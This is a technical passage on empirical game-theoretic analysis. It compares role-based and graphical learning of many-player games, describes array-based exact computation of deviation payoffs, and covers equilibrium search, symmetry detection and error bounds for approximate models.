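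Changing the sampling probabilities is a better remedy, and it requires no extra queries. If Y and Z each choose their first strategy with probability 0.7, they differ 42 per cent of the time and the prediction error without neighbours is 0.244. When Y chooses the first strategy, Z differs with probability 0.3, and when Y chooses the second, Z differs with probability 0.7. Adding Y to the model therefore reduces the error to 0.21, a drop that is easy to detect with a few hundred samples. Some other payoff function could hide a neighbour at these probabilities. But if Y and Z have two strategies each, a real effect of Y cannot cancel out at two different probabilities for Z, so an analyst can guard against this by sampling from more than one mixture.

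Testing pairs of players would also work. The other 99 players form 4,851 pairs, few enough to test for each player, but this could still miss combinations of three neighbours. The method of Fearnley and colleagues would find the link too, because it changes one player's strategy while holding all the others fixed, and switching Y alone always changes X's risky payoff by 1.

### Between symmetry and sparsity

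Li and Wellman's last experiment shows what happens when a game fits neither assumption exactly. Each of 100 players chooses a level of criminal activity of 0, 0.5 or 1. The payoff has two parts:

$$u_i = y_i - \zeta x_i$$

The first part, $y_i$, increases with the player's own level and decreases as others commit more crime, because criminals compete. It depends on the population's total, so it treats all the others alike. The second part, $x_i$, is a cost that increases with the player's own level but decreases as the player's network neighbours become more active. At $\zeta = 0$ the game is fully symmetric. As $\zeta$ grows, the network matters more and the game becomes more like a graphical game.

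Each method had 1,000 queries and a single round of learning, and Li and Wellman averaged the results over 10 runs. K-Roles, set to find two roles, had the lowest regret towards the symmetric end. G3L had the lowest regret towards the sparse end, but K-Roles nearly matched it there.

G3L is at a disadvantage when the game is nearly symmetric. When everyone's crime affects everyone else, a small payoff table has to leave out most of the players who matter. The table replaces their choices with the average in the data, which is wrong if the population behaves differently in equilibrium. K-Roles takes the number of players at each level as an input, so its model can at least respond to a change in the total.

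K-Roles did well near the sparse end because players in similar network positions have similar incentives, even if they have different neighbours. Li and Wellman conclude that sparsity can give rise to symmetry. Suppose the neighbours' effects add up and everyone's activity averages 0.5. A player with two neighbours then expects a total of 1 from them, and a player with eight expects 4, whoever the neighbours are. Two roles, one for well-connected players and one for the rest, could therefore capture much of the network's effect on incentives.

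That explanation depends on neighbours behaving alike. Imagine 100 players in a circle, each of whom earns 1 for every adjacent player who chooses differently. If players alternate around the circle, everyone earns 2. All of them have two neighbours and the same average payoffs, so clustering cannot separate the odd-numbered players from the even-numbered ones. If K-Roles treats them as one role, its solution will be for everyone to toss a coin, which earns each player 1 on average. This is also an equilibrium, so checking its regret would not reveal the better, alternating one. A graphical model can represent both equilibria.

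The experiment covers one family of games and only 10 runs, so it does not establish that roles are a good substitute for networks in general. Still, it suggests trying K-Roles on a network game before doing the work of learning its graph, especially if neighbours' effects are roughly additive.

### Matching the players' actions

K-Roles requires a common set of actions whose labels mean the same thing for every player. Suppose 100 identical traders can bid high, medium or low, but the simulator lists these strategies in a different order for different traders. There are six orders, so one real role looks like six. If the algorithm puts all the traders in one role anyway, its count of players choosing "strategy 1" mixes high bids with low ones and predicts very little.

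Strategy labels are usually clear when people write the strategies by hand, but much less clear when reinforcement learning trains separate strategies for each player, as in policy-space response oracles. The third neural network trained for one player may behave nothing like the third trained for another. Before clustering the players, an analyst would have to decide which networks correspond or let every player choose from one shared pool.

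Li and Wellman point out that players with different action sets could not share a role, so allowing for them would only add a constraint to the clustering. Learning which of one player's actions correspond to which of another's is harder, and they leave that problem open. With five actions, there are 120 ways to match one player's list to another's, and each additional player multiplies that number by 120. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams* notes that some symmetries of a game become visible only after renaming actions. Finding symmetries can be computationally hard even with a complete payoff table, and *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) proves hardness results for games with as few as two players.

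G3L avoids the problem because it gives every player a separate payoff table. Renaming a neighbour's actions rearranges the table's entries without changing the prediction error. However, G3L cannot pool data from similar players. In a 300-player game, one query can give K-Roles about 100 samples for each of three payoff functions, while G3L gets one sample for each of 300 tables.

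## Exact computation for symmetric games with hundreds of players

An analyst who has simulated every profile of a symmetric game still has to solve the game, and each step of replicator dynamics requires new sums over all opponent configurations. To avoid this work, analysts have often approximated games whose payoffs they could have listed in full.

Wiedenbeck and Brinkman made the search for equilibria about ten thousand times faster by changing how the computer stores the payoffs. An analyst who knows the payoffs can use their method to solve a symmetric game with hundreds of players and a few strategies without reducing it. The method is exact in the sense that its sums include every configuration. The payoffs may still be noisy estimates, and the search still returns approximate equilibria.

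### From a dictionary to arrays

The baseline was a dictionary that maps each profile's counts to the payoff for each strategy in use. To compute the deviation payoff to strategy $a$, the program goes through the profiles one at a time, skipping those in which nobody plays $a$. For each remaining profile, it removes one player from $a$ to leave the opponents, calculates the multinomial coefficient and the product of probabilities, and multiplies them by the payoff.

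Wiedenbeck and Brinkman first replaced the dictionary with two arrays, one of counts and one of payoffs. Each array has a row for each strategy and a column for each profile. The arithmetic stays the same, but the processor can apply each operation to many columns at once. Looking up a single pure profile becomes less direct, but this matters little because solvers spend far more time on mixed profiles.

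The next addition was a third array for the multinomial coefficients. Each coefficient depends only on the counts, so the program can calculate it once and reuse it for every mixture in the search.

### Storing opponents instead of profiles

The payoff array still wastes space. With $n$ players and $m$ strategies it has $m\binom{n+m-1}{n}$ entries, but a strategy has no payoff in a profile where nobody plays it. For each strategy there are $\binom{n+m-2}{n}$ such profiles, because all $n$ players must then choose among the other $m-1$ strategies. Subtracting these blanks leaves

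$$m\left[\binom{n+m-1}{n} - \binom{n+m-2}{n}\right] = m\binom{n+m-2}{n-1}$$

This is the size of an array with one column for each configuration of the $n-1$ opponents. Such an array has no blanks, because every strategy has a payoff against every configuration. With three players and three strategies, the profile array has $3 \times 10 = 30$ entries, 12 of them blank, like the 12 dashes in the auction's count table. The configuration array has $3 \times 6 = 18$ entries.

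Wiedenbeck and Brinkman illustrate the calculation with a small game. Three players each choose 1, 2 or 3. A player whose number is unique receives that number, two players who match each lose it, and if all three match they receive nothing. Suppose the opponents choose the numbers with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4:

| Opponents on 1, 2, 3 | Orderings | Probability | Payoff to 1 | Payoff to 2 | Payoff to 3 |
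|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.10 | −1 | −2 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 0.08 | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| 0, 2, 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0.40 | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| 0, 0, 2 | 1 | 0.16 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

To find the deviation payoff to 1 from profiles, the program picks out the six profiles in which somebody plays 1, removes one such player from each, and works out the probability of what remains:

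$$u_1 = 0(0.1)^2 - 2(0.1)(0.5) - 2(0.1)(0.4) + (0.5)^2 + 2(0.5)(0.4) + (0.4)^2 = 0.63$$

With configurations, it multiplies the probability column by the payoffs to 1 and adds:

$$u_1 = 0 - 0.10 - 0.08 + 0.25 + 0.40 + 0.16 = 0.63$$

The profile method must then select a different six profiles for strategy 2 and another six for strategy 3. It calculates 18 probabilities, although only six are different. The configuration method calculates those six once and uses them for all three strategies, giving −0.50 for strategy 2 and −0.36 for strategy 3.

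In large games, this reuse matters much more than the reduction in storage. The profile array is larger than the configuration array by a factor of $(n+m-1)/n$, which is 1.67 in the small game but only 1.05 with 100 players and six strategies. The reuse cuts the number of probability calculations by a factor of about $m$, regardless of the number of players.

### Folding in the weights and taking logarithms

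Each term of the sum is a payoff times a multinomial coefficient times a product of probabilities. Only the product of probabilities changes during a search, so the program can multiply each payoff by its coefficient in advance and store the result. For the configuration 0, 1, 1, it stores $2 \times 1 = 2$ as the weighted payoff to strategy 1, and during the search it multiplies this by $0.5 \times 0.4$ to get 0.40. (At this step, the published worked example prints probabilities that already include the coefficients, which would count them twice, but its totals are correct.)

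The coefficients soon become too large for ordinary integers. A signed 64-bit integer can hold values up to about $9.2 \times 10^{18}$. With five strategies and 33 players, the 32 opponents can split into groups of 6, 6, 6, 7 and 7 in about $2.8 \times 10^{19}$ ways. These are the largest games that avoid an overflow:

| Strategies | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 19 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
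| Most players | 67 | 44 | 36 | 32 | 29 | 25 | 21 |

Wiedenbeck and Brinkman avoid the problem by storing the logarithm of each weighted payoff. Multiplication then becomes addition and powers become multiplication, which also speeds up the calculation slightly:

$$u_a(\sigma) = \sum_c \exp\Big(\lambda_a(c) + \sum_b c_b \ln \sigma(b)\Big)$$

Here $\lambda_a(c)$ is the stored logarithm for strategy $a$ and configuration $c$. Negative numbers have no logarithm, so the program first rescales the payoffs to run from 0.00001 to 1,000, which leaves the players' incentives unchanged. In the small game, a payoff of 1 becomes 666.67. For the configuration 0, 1, 1, the program stores $\ln(2 \times 666.67) = 7.195$, adds $\ln 0.5 + \ln 0.4 = -1.609$, and exponentiates the total to get 266.67. The six terms for strategy 1 sum to 605, which is 0.63 on the original scale.

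Using logarithms could have reduced precision, so Wiedenbeck and Brinkman generated ten random games for each combination of 2 to 512 players and 2 to 20 strategies that fit in a gigabyte, and tested 1,000 mixtures in each. All errors were at least seven orders of magnitude smaller than the range of payoffs. The largest occurred in games with hundreds of players using 32-bit arithmetic, and an analyst might prefer 64-bit numbers for such games.

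### Graphics processors, batches and timings

The calculation is now a short sequence of simple operations on large arrays, which graphics processors handle well. Moving it to one required almost no new code. A graphics processor can also process a batch of mixtures at once, so searches from many starting points advance together. Batches help most in small games, because a single mixture can occupy the whole processor in a large game. Batches also use a lot of memory. With 128 players and four strategies, a batch of 64 mixtures needs an intermediate array of about 92 million numbers.

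The same arrays provide the slopes that gradient descent needs. To find how $u_a$ changes with the probability of strategy $s$, the program multiplies each term of the sum by $c_s/\sigma(s)$ before adding. It must do this for every pair of strategies, which is the main reason gradient descent took about ten times as long as replicator dynamics in the tests.

Wiedenbeck and Brinkman ran the timings on an AMD Threadripper 2990WX processor and NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards. With four strategies, the final version computed deviation payoffs for 1,024 mixtures in a 384-player game, which has 9.5 million configurations, in less time than the dictionary took for a 12-player game, which has 455 profiles. In searches from 100 starting mixtures with 1,000 steps each, replicator dynamics ran about ten thousand times faster than in the previous implementation. With 512 players and four strategies,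 100 runs of either replicator dynamics or gradient descent took a reasonable time.

Part of the speedup comes from the hardware, since the dictionary ran on an ordinary processor, so an analyst without a graphics card will gain less. But Wellman and colleagues understate the achievement when they describe the baseline as a matrix representation. The dictionary already stored how many players chose each strategy rather than which players did, so the speedup comes on top of the saving from symmetry.

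### Why many strategies are harder than many players

Swapping the number of opponents with the number of strategies minus one doesn't change the number of configurations. For example, a game with 20 players and three strategies has 210 configurations, and so does a game with three players and 20 strategies. The second game has more payoffs, 4,200 instead of 630, but both are tiny.

Finding equilibria gets harder as the number of strategies grows, because there are more mixtures to search. The space of mixtures has two dimensions with three strategies and 19 with 20 strategies. If every probability has to be a multiple of one tenth, there are 66 mixtures over three strategies and about 20 million over 20. The number of players doesn't affect these figures. Wiedenbeck and Brinkman report that with many strategies, a single run of replicator dynamics or gradient descent is much less likely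 to find an equilibrium, and that algorithms guaranteed to find one are usually too slow to be practical.

Whether a symmetric equilibrium can be computed efficiently also depends on how the number of strategies grows relative to the number of players. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, prove that an algorithm can find a symmetric equilibrium to any desired precision in time polynomial in $n^m$, where $n$ is the number of players and $m$ the number of strategies. For every possible support, the algorithm solves a system of polynomial equations and inequalities requiring that all strategies in the support earn the same and no other strategy earns more. If the number of strategies grows slowly enough relative to the number of players, the running time is polynomial in the size of the count table. With a fixed number of players and a growing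 number of strategies, the problem is PPAD-complete. The algorithm isn't a practical solver, because $n^m$ is already $10^{12}$ for 100 players and six strategies.

Further symmetries can make a game with many strategies easy to solve. In one version of rock-paper-scissors, any number of players choose among $m$ strategies arranged in a circle. Each strategy beats one neighbour and loses to the other, and a player's payoff is wins minus losses. Rotating the circle leaves the game unchanged, so a profile that respects every symmetry must give all the strategies equal probability, and no search is needed. Two actions belong to the same orbit if some symmetry of the game carries one to the other. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* generalises the example with a polynomial-time algorithm for finding an equilibrium that respects the symmetries of a game with a fixed number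 of orbits. The problem is PPAD-complete in general.

Requiring a symmetric equilibrium can also make a problem harder. The same paper takes any symmetric two-player game with payoffs between 0 and 1 and adds a strategy that gives both players −10 if both use it and 2 if only one does. The new game has an obvious asymmetric equilibrium, in which one player uses the new strategy and the other uses any of the original strategies. In a symmetric equilibrium, both players must randomise, and their probabilities on the original strategies must be in the same proportions as in a symmetric equilibrium of the original game. Finding a symmetric equilibrium of the new game is therefore as hard as finding one of the original game.

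### Searching small supports

An analyst with many strategies can first look for equilibria that use only a few of them. In *Simple Search Methods For Finding A Nash Equilibrium*, Porter, Nudelman and Shoham found that an ordinary backtracking search performs well against established algorithms if it favours supports that are small and similar in size across players. In a symmetric profile, all players have the same support, so the search can be ordered by support size alone.

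The arrays need only a small change to cover deviations to strategies outside a mixture's support. Suppose 100 players have 20 strategies, and the analyst is considering mixtures over three of them. The 99 opponents use only those three, so they have 5,050 possible configurations. The configuration array keeps its three rows, while the payoff array gets a row for each of the 20 strategies. The solver can then find an equilibrium among the three and compute the payoff to all 17 possible deviations from it. This requires simulating 5,151 profiles inside the support and $17 \times 5{,}050 = 85{,}850$ in which one player deviates. The full count table would have about $5 \times 10^{21}$ profiles.

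Wellman and colleagues describe a search built on this idea for games with missing payoffs. They call a subset of strategies a complete subgame if the analyst has simulated every profile that uses only those strategies. The search works as follows:

1. Solve each complete subgame that the analyst cannot enlarge without simulating more profiles.
2. Treat each solution as a candidate unless a deviation with known payoffs already beats it.
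3. Simulate the candidate's missing deviations. If any strategy earns more than the candidate by over $\varepsilon$, that strategy refutes it. If none does, the candidate is confirmed as an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium of the estimated game.
4. If no candidate survives, add the best deviation to the support of a refuted candidate, simulate the new subgame and repeat.

In the three-bidder auction, suppose the analyst starts with the fractions 0.5 and 0.7, which requires four profiles. The only equilibrium of this subgame is everyone bidding 0.5. To test it against 0.3, the analyst simulates one bidder at 0.3 and two at 0.5. The deviator earns 36.9 instead of 36.8, which refutes the candidate if $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. The analyst then completes the subgame of 0.3 and 0.5 with two more profiles, and its only equilibrium is everyone bidding 0.3. In one further profile, switching to 0.7 lowers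 a bidder's payoff from 51.5 to 28.9, which confirms the equilibrium after eight of the ten profiles. Starting with 0.3 alone would have taken three. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.2, the search would have stopped at 0.5, because a gain of 0.1 would not have refuted it.

Adding the best deviation doesn't always lead to an equilibrium. Wellman and colleagues give an example with three players and strategies A, B and C. When only A and B are available, everyone plays A, but C is then the best response. With A and C, everyone plays C, but B is the best response. With B and C, everyone plays B, but A is the best response. The search has tried every pair, but the true equilibrium uses all three strategies. To find it, the analyst must simulate the one missing profile, in which each player chooses a different strategy. The search therefore needs a fallback rule that enlarges some subgame, and in the worst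 case it simulates every profile.

The earlier paper *Searching for Approximate Equilibria in Empirical Games* (Jordan, Vorobeychik and Wellman, 2008) describes algorithms that search for equilibria by simulating candidates and their possible deviations. One algorithm looks for pure profiles. For each profile it has simulated, it keeps a lower bound on regret, which is the largest gain from any deviation tested so far. It repeatedly picks the profile with the lowest bound and tests another deviation from it. According to the survey, this usually confirms a profile with low regret after simulating a small fraction of the game.

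### Faster sums do not save any queries

Switching from profiles to opponent configurations doesn't change the number of simulator runs. The payoff to strategy $a$ against configuration $c$ comes from the profile formed by adding one player on $a$ to $c$, so the analyst still has to simulate every profile at least once to fill the array.

With 100 players and six strategies, the number of configurations is

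$$\binom{104}{5} = 91{,}962{,}520$$

The two final arrays have six rows each, or about 1.1 billion numbers in all. At four bytes each, they take 4.4 gigabytes. The solver needs a similar amount for its intermediate results, and the cards in the tests have 11 gigabytes, so the game fits. To fill the payoff array, however, the analyst must simulate 96,560,646 profiles. The last column of this table assumes a fast simulator that takes one second per run and a single run of each profile:

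| Strategies, with 100 players | Configurations | Memory for both arrays | Profiles to simulate | Simulation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5,050 | 0.1 MB | 5,151 | 86 minutes |
| 4 | 171,700 | 5.5 MB | 176,851 | 2 days |
| 5 | 4,421,275 | 177 MB | 4,598,126 | 53 days |
| 6 | 91,962,520 | 4.4 GB | 96,560,646 | 3 years |
| 7 | 1,609,344,100 | 90 GB | 1,705,904,746 | 54 years |

Simulation time becomes a problem at five strategies, before memory does at seven. Averaging 20 runs of each profile to reduce noise would increase the 53 days to almost three years. At seven hours per run, as in the supply-chain competition, simulating even three strategies would take about four years.

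Wiedenbeck and Brinkman conclude that approximation is now necessary only for games too large to list explicitly, which is true when a formula supplies the payoffs. When a simulator supplies them, the limit is usually the number of profiles the analyst can simulate. A deviation-preserving reduction of the six-strategy game to four players needs 336 profiles, which takes less than six minutes at one second each. The learning methods of Sokota and colleagues used up to 5,000 queries in games with 100 players and five strategies, which would take up to 83 minutes at the same rate. Both approaches introduce errors that the full payoff table would avoid, but simulating the full table would take too long.

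Exact computation can still improve these approximations. With 100 players and five strategies, an analyst using Gaussian process regression could predict all 22 million payoffs once, store them in 177 megabytes and compute the sums exactly, instead of sampling or integrating. This would remove the averaging error but not the prediction error.

The new arrays also allow better tests of player reductions. Researchers could repeat Wiedenbeck and Wellman's twelve-agent comparisons with 100 agents, provided a formula generates the payoffs.

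### Several roles and action graphs

Most of these improvements carry over to role-symmetric games, but storing opponent configurations is less attractive there. With ten buyers and ten sellers, a buyer faces nine buyers and ten sellers, while a seller faces ten buyers and nine sellers, so the two roles need separate arrays. If each role has two strategies, each role's array covers $10 \times 11 = 110$ configurations, and the arrays for both roles hold 1,320 numbers. Arrays based on full profiles hold 968, including 44 blank payoffs. Wiedenbeck and Brinkman present the choice as a trade-off between slightly less storage and slightly simpler calculations, and the Python version of gameanalysis stores full profiles.

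For symmetric action-graph games, each strategy gets its own pair of arrays, covering only the strategies linked to it. The program groups opponents who play any other strategy into one extra category, as Jiang and colleagues do. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Action-Graph Games* (Jiang and Leyton-Brown, 2006) had already shown that expected payoffs can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the compact form. The array version adds precomputed weights, logarithms and parallel arithmetic, which speed up the calculation in practice. The program can no longer share one set of probabilities among all the strategies, since each has different neighbours, but the arrays are usually so small that this hardly matters.

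With 100 drivers and six roads, the commuters' game has 600 payoffs, while the general six-strategy game has 552 million. Moving the drivers from road to road one at a time, as before, covers every level of traffic in 501 profiles. At one second per run, this takes less than nine minutes instead of three years.

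## When the structure is present, and the error when it holds only roughly

These savings are useful only if the players are interchangeable or are unaffected by most of the others. Sometimes an analyst knows this from how the simulator works. More often, the players are only roughly alike, or distant players have small effects, and the analyst needs to know how wrong the model's equilibria could be.

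### Where symmetry and sparsity come from

The simplest source of symmetry is identical agents. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* lists mass-produced robots, websites that treat all users equally, and voting rules that ignore who cast which vote as examples. The surroundings need not be symmetric. Two identical taxis are still interchangeable in a town with an irregular layout, as long as they start in the same place or draw their starting places from the same distribution.

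Symmetry also requires the players to share a set of strategies. In the pricing study by Luo and colleagues, two sellers choose among ten combinations of a pretrained policy and a learning rate. When the sellers' costs are equal, it doesn't matter which seller uses which combination, so 55 pairings cover the game. When one seller's cost is 1 and the other's is 0.8, each trains its policies for its own cost, so their strategy sets differ and all 100 pairings are needed.

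The equilibria differ too. With both costs at 1, in one equilibrium both sellers use a fast-adapting collusive policy and capture about 70 per cent of the extra profit that full collusion would bring. With unequal costs, the lower-cost seller uses only policies with little collusion and the other uses only policies from the more collusive groups, so no single mixture could describe both sellers. Collusion no longer persists. An earlier study by Emilio Calvano and co-workers gave both sellers the same algorithm settings and found 76 per cent of full collusion even when one seller's cost was twice the other's. Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to each seller choosing its own strategy, though their sellers also had far less time to learn.

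Assigning roles at random also creates symmetry. In Bach or Stravinsky, the row player prefers Bach and the column player prefers Stravinsky. If a coin toss decides who plays which role, two people who choose the same concert each have an expected payoff of $(3+2)/2 = 2.5$, whichever concert it is. The averaged game is symmetric, and it has an equilibrium in which each player chooses a concert by tossing a coin.

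That equilibrium applies only to people who choose before they know their seat. Someone who already has the row seat can gain 0.25 by always going to Bach, as the regret calculation for the original game showed. An analyst who averages payoffs over seats is therefore modelling a choice made before seats are known, and the result can be wrong for players who choose after learning their seat.

Strategies can instead be complete plans, such as "Bach in the row seat, Stravinsky in the column seat". If seats are assigned at random, the game of choosing plans is exactly symmetric, and a plan that is optimal before the seats are assigned is also optimal in every seat the player might get. But $m$ strategies and $r$ different seats give $m^r$ plans, which is about 3.5 billion for three strategies and twenty seats, so separate roles usually take less computation.

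*For Learning in Symmetric Teams* considers two robots on the same team. Only one can use a resource, which is worth 6 to a robot with high need and 4 to one with low need. Each robot knows only its own need, and high and low are equally likely. If only one robot grabs the resource, that robot gets it. If both grab, they destroy it, and if neither does, one gets it at random. The best plan for both robots to share is to grab with probability 1/6 when need is high and never when it is low, for an expected team payoff of 5.04. (The paper gives 4.28 because it undervalues the cases in which neither robot grabs.) Letting only one designated robot grab, and only when its need is high, would raise the expected payoff to 5.25.

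The rules of a contest can also guarantee symmetry, and knowing this can save a lot of simulation. In *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019) sampled a game with two players and two strategies until they could tell, with 90 per cent confidence, which strategy did better in each comparison. This took 244 simulated matches without using symmetry, but only 20 once they used the fact that the game was symmetric and the two payoffs always summed to 1. In such a game, two players with the same strategy must expect 0.5 each, and a match between different strategies also shows what would happen with the seats reversed, so they had only one profile left to sample.

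This is a single example, and the saving depends on the payoffs actually being symmetric. If the player in the first seat won 60 per cent of matches between equals, as might happen in a board game where one side moves first, the assumed 0.5 would be off by 0.1. The analyst wouldn't notice, because the method never simulates matches between equals.

Sparsity comes from limits on who can affect whom, such as those set by the layout of plots or the wiring of a network. Effects that fade with distance never reach zero, so distance alone usually makes a game only approximately sparse.

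### Searching for symmetries

An analyst who has a complete payoff table but doesn't know the game's rules could use a computer to find the game's symmetries. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* defines a symmetry as a relabelling of players and actions that leaves the payoffs unchanged and keeps each player's actions together. It calls a game totally symmetric if it is symmetric in the ordinary sense, as the commuters' game is.

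A game can have symmetries even if swapping its players changes it. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Swapping the players alone changes who wins on a match, but swapping them and also turning over one player's coin leaves the game unchanged.

Deciding whether a game has any symmetry of this broader kind is as hard as graph automorphism, the problem of telling whether the points of a network can be rearranged without changing its links. Deciding whether some symmetry maps one player to another is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of telling whether two networks are the same apart from their labels. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for either problem. Both hardness results hold even for two-player zero-sum games, where the difficulty comes from the number of actions.

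Some cases are easier:

- If the action labels already correspond, a program can test for total symmetry by swapping each pair of players. This takes time proportional to the square of the number of players times the number of profiles.
- A program can find all symmetries that only reorder players, or only reorder one player's actions, in polynomial time.
- If the number of actions per player is bounded, it can find every symmetry in polynomial time.

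These times are polynomial in the size of the full payoff table, which has 70 billion entries for twenty players with three strategies each. The easy cases therefore help little with the large games where symmetry would save the most. A compact form does not solve the problem either, because finding symmetries is at least as hard as graph automorphism for graphical games in which all players have the same payoff and two actions each.

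Once the symmetries are known, the analyst can look for an equilibrium that respects them, meaning that actions which a symmetry maps to each other have equal probability. Nash proved that one always exists. In two-player zero-sum games, a program can find an equilibrium that respects every symmetry, without identifying any of them, by choosing the one with the smallest sum of squared probabilities. If a symmetry turned that equilibrium into a different one, their average would also be an equilibrium and would have a smaller sum, which is a contradiction.

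In team games, where all players receive the same payoff, requiring an equilibrium to be symmetric can make it harder to find. A program can find an equilibrium by picking the largest entry in the payoff table, but that equilibrium may not be symmetric. Finding a symmetric one is complete for CLS, a class of problems associated with gradient descent, and has no known polynomial-time algorithm.

The requirement can also change which equilibrium is best. Suppose two players each name a colour and are paid only if they match, receiving 10 for red and 12 for yellow, blue or green. Yellow, blue and green are interchangeable, so a symmetric profile must give them equal probability. Randomising over them gives an expected payoff of only 4, so the best choice is for both players to name red.

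If the payoffs for yellow, blue and green change to 11.9, 12 and 12.1, the three colours are no longer symmetric under the exact definition, and nothing rules out both players naming green. The paper cites an argument by Eric van Damme that slight uncertainty about the payoffs could still be reason enough to name red, but it leaves a general treatment of approximate symmetry to future work. This is a large gap for empirical games, because two noisy estimates almost never match exactly, so an exact search would usually find no symmetry.

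### How far an approximate model can mislead

The standard bound for noisy payoff estimates applies just as well to errors from a wrong assumption about structure. Let $u$ be the true payoffs and $\hat u$ the payoffs in the model, and suppose they never differ by more than $d$. Expected payoffs are weighted averages, so they cannot differ by more than $d$ either. If $\sigma$ is an exact equilibrium of the model, then for any player $i$ and any alternative strategy $s_i$,

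$$u_i(s_i, \sigma_{-i}) \;\le\; \hat u_i(s_i, \sigma_{-i}) + d \;\le\; \hat u_i(\sigma) + d \;\le\; u_i(\sigma) + 2d$$

The middle step holds because no player can gain by deviating in the model, so the true regret is at most $2d$. If the model's payoffs also have sampling error of up to $\tau$, the bound becomes $2(d + \tau)$. More simulation reduces $\tau$ but not $d$.

Conversely, by a similar argument, every true equilibrium has regret of at most $2d$ in the model, so the set of all profiles with model regret up to $2d$ includes every true equilibrium. Wellman and colleagues add that every profile in this set has true regret of at most $4d$.

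*For Learning in Symmetric Teams* applies the bound to common-payoff games, where a symmetric profile that no small symmetric change can improve is an equilibrium. If each payoff changes by at most $\epsilon$, that profile has regret of at most $2\epsilon$. The paper gives a game "not being perfectly symmetric" as one reason for such a discrepancy. If a profile is instead at total variation distance $\delta$ from the local optimum, meaning that no event's probability differs by more than $\delta$, its regret is at most $4\delta$ times the largest absolute payoff.

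These are worst-case limits, and actual regret can be far lower. Wellman and colleagues estimate a small two-bidder auction from 20 samples per profile. With 95 per cent confidence, every estimated payoff is within 5.63 of its true value, so the bound on regret is more than 11, but the true regret of the estimated equilibrium is 0.01.

The bound can be loose because only errors in payoff differences affect regret. If a distant factory lowers a landowner's payoff by 5 whatever the landowner builds, leaving the factory out of the model makes each of the landowner's payoffs wrong by 5 but doesn't change any incentive. Bounding the error in the gain from switching strategies gives a tighter limit. If the model understates that gain by at most $g$, its equilibria have regret of at most $g$ in the true game.

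As with learned payoffs, the model needs to be accurate only near the equilibrium, and errors elsewhere matter only if they misdirect the search. In the three-bidder auction, the equilibrium in which everyone uses 0.3 depends on three of the table's 18 payoffs. The next-best strategy has a payoff 7.3 lower, so the equilibrium holds if these three estimates are each within 3.65 of the truth.

For mixed profiles, each error counts in proportion to the probability of the profile where it occurs. If 100 players each choose a given strategy with probability 0.3, a player usually faces between 21 and 38 others who choose it. Moderate errors outside this range hardly affect regret at that mixture.

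### Players who are only roughly alike

When an analyst puts players in one role, $d$ is the largest gap between any player's true payoff and the payoff the model assigns to the role. One unusual player can make $d$ large. If 99 players get 0 in some situation and the hundredth gets 1, the role's average is 0.01, which is wrong by 0.99 for the hundredth player.

Large payoff gaps do not always matter, though. Suppose commuters value their time at 20 to 40 pence a minute, and the model uses 30 pence for everyone. On a 30-minute trip, the model's cost is off by up to £3, so the bound on regret is £6. But if the roads are free, every commuter wants the quickest one, and the model's equilibria are exact.

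Suppose one road has a £1.50 toll and is five minutes quicker in the model's equilibrium. A driver who values time at 30 pence a minute is indifferent between the roads. One who values it at 40 pence prefers the toll road by 50 pence, and one who values it at 20 pence prefers the free road by the same amount. So no driver can gain more than 50 pence by switching, which is a twelfth of what the general bound allows.

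Players can also be alike without being freely interchangeable. Ham (2013), in *Notions of Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games*, gives an example that works like three people sitting in a circle. Moving everyone round by one seat leaves the game unchanged, but swapping two people does not. Each player chooses a or b, with these payoffs:

| Next player, previous player | a, a | a, b | b, a | b, b |
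|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff to a** | 1 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| **Payoff to b** | 4 | 8 | 5 | 2 |

A count table merges the two middle columns. If it uses their averages, the payoff is 5 for a and 6.5 for b when the other two players choose different actions. The largest error is 2, so the bound on regret is 4.

In the count table, two players on b and one on a form an equilibrium. But in the true game, the player on b whose next neighbour also plays b earns 5 and could earn 7 by switching. The true game has no pure equilibrium, because each player does best by choosing the opposite of the next player, and three players in a circle cannot all do that.

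The count table's symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which everyone plays b with probability 0.57, is still exact. When the other two players use the same mixture, the two middle columns are equally likely, so their average is the right number. A count model can therefore give good symmetric equilibria but be inaccurate for profiles in which the players behave differently.

### Many weak effects or a few strong ones

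For a graphical game, $d$ depends on the combined effect of all the players left out of a player's table, whereas Kearns and Mansour's bounded-influence condition limits the effect of each player individually. Suppose a game has 100 players, and each player's table covers the player and four neighbours. If each of the other 95 can shift the player's payoff by at most 0.001, then together they can shift it by at most 0.095, since we can change their strategies one at a time and add up the shifts. The model's equilibria therefore have regret of at most 0.19.

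The actual error is usually smaller. If the omitted players' effects add up and each has two strategies, the error in an expected payoff is the sum of each player's effect times the difference between how often that player plays a given strategy in the data and in equilibrium. If all 95 play a strategy half the time in the data and 60 per cent of the time in equilibrium, the error is at most $95 \times 0.001 \times 0.1 = 0.0095$.

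Enlarging the neighbourhoods to include such weak effects can increase the total error. With 1,000 queries, two strategies per player and the noise in Li and Wellman's tests, raising the limit on neighbourhood size from six to nine increases the typical noise error from 0.06 to 0.16. If each of the three extra neighbours shifts payoffs by at most 0.001, including them removes at most 0.003 of structural error.

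Counting suits a different pattern of effects. Suppose strategy A gains value from every other player who also chooses it. In one version of the game, four neighbours add 0.2 each and the other 95 players add 0.001 each. In another, all 99 add 0.009 each, so the total is almost the same. A graphical model keeps four neighbours and ignores what the others add, while a count model gives every player the average effect:

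| Effects on a player's payoff from A | Largest error, graph | Largest error, counts |
|---|---|---|
| Four of 0.2 and 95 of 0.001 | 0.095 | 0.764 |
| 99 of 0.009 | 0.855 | 0 |

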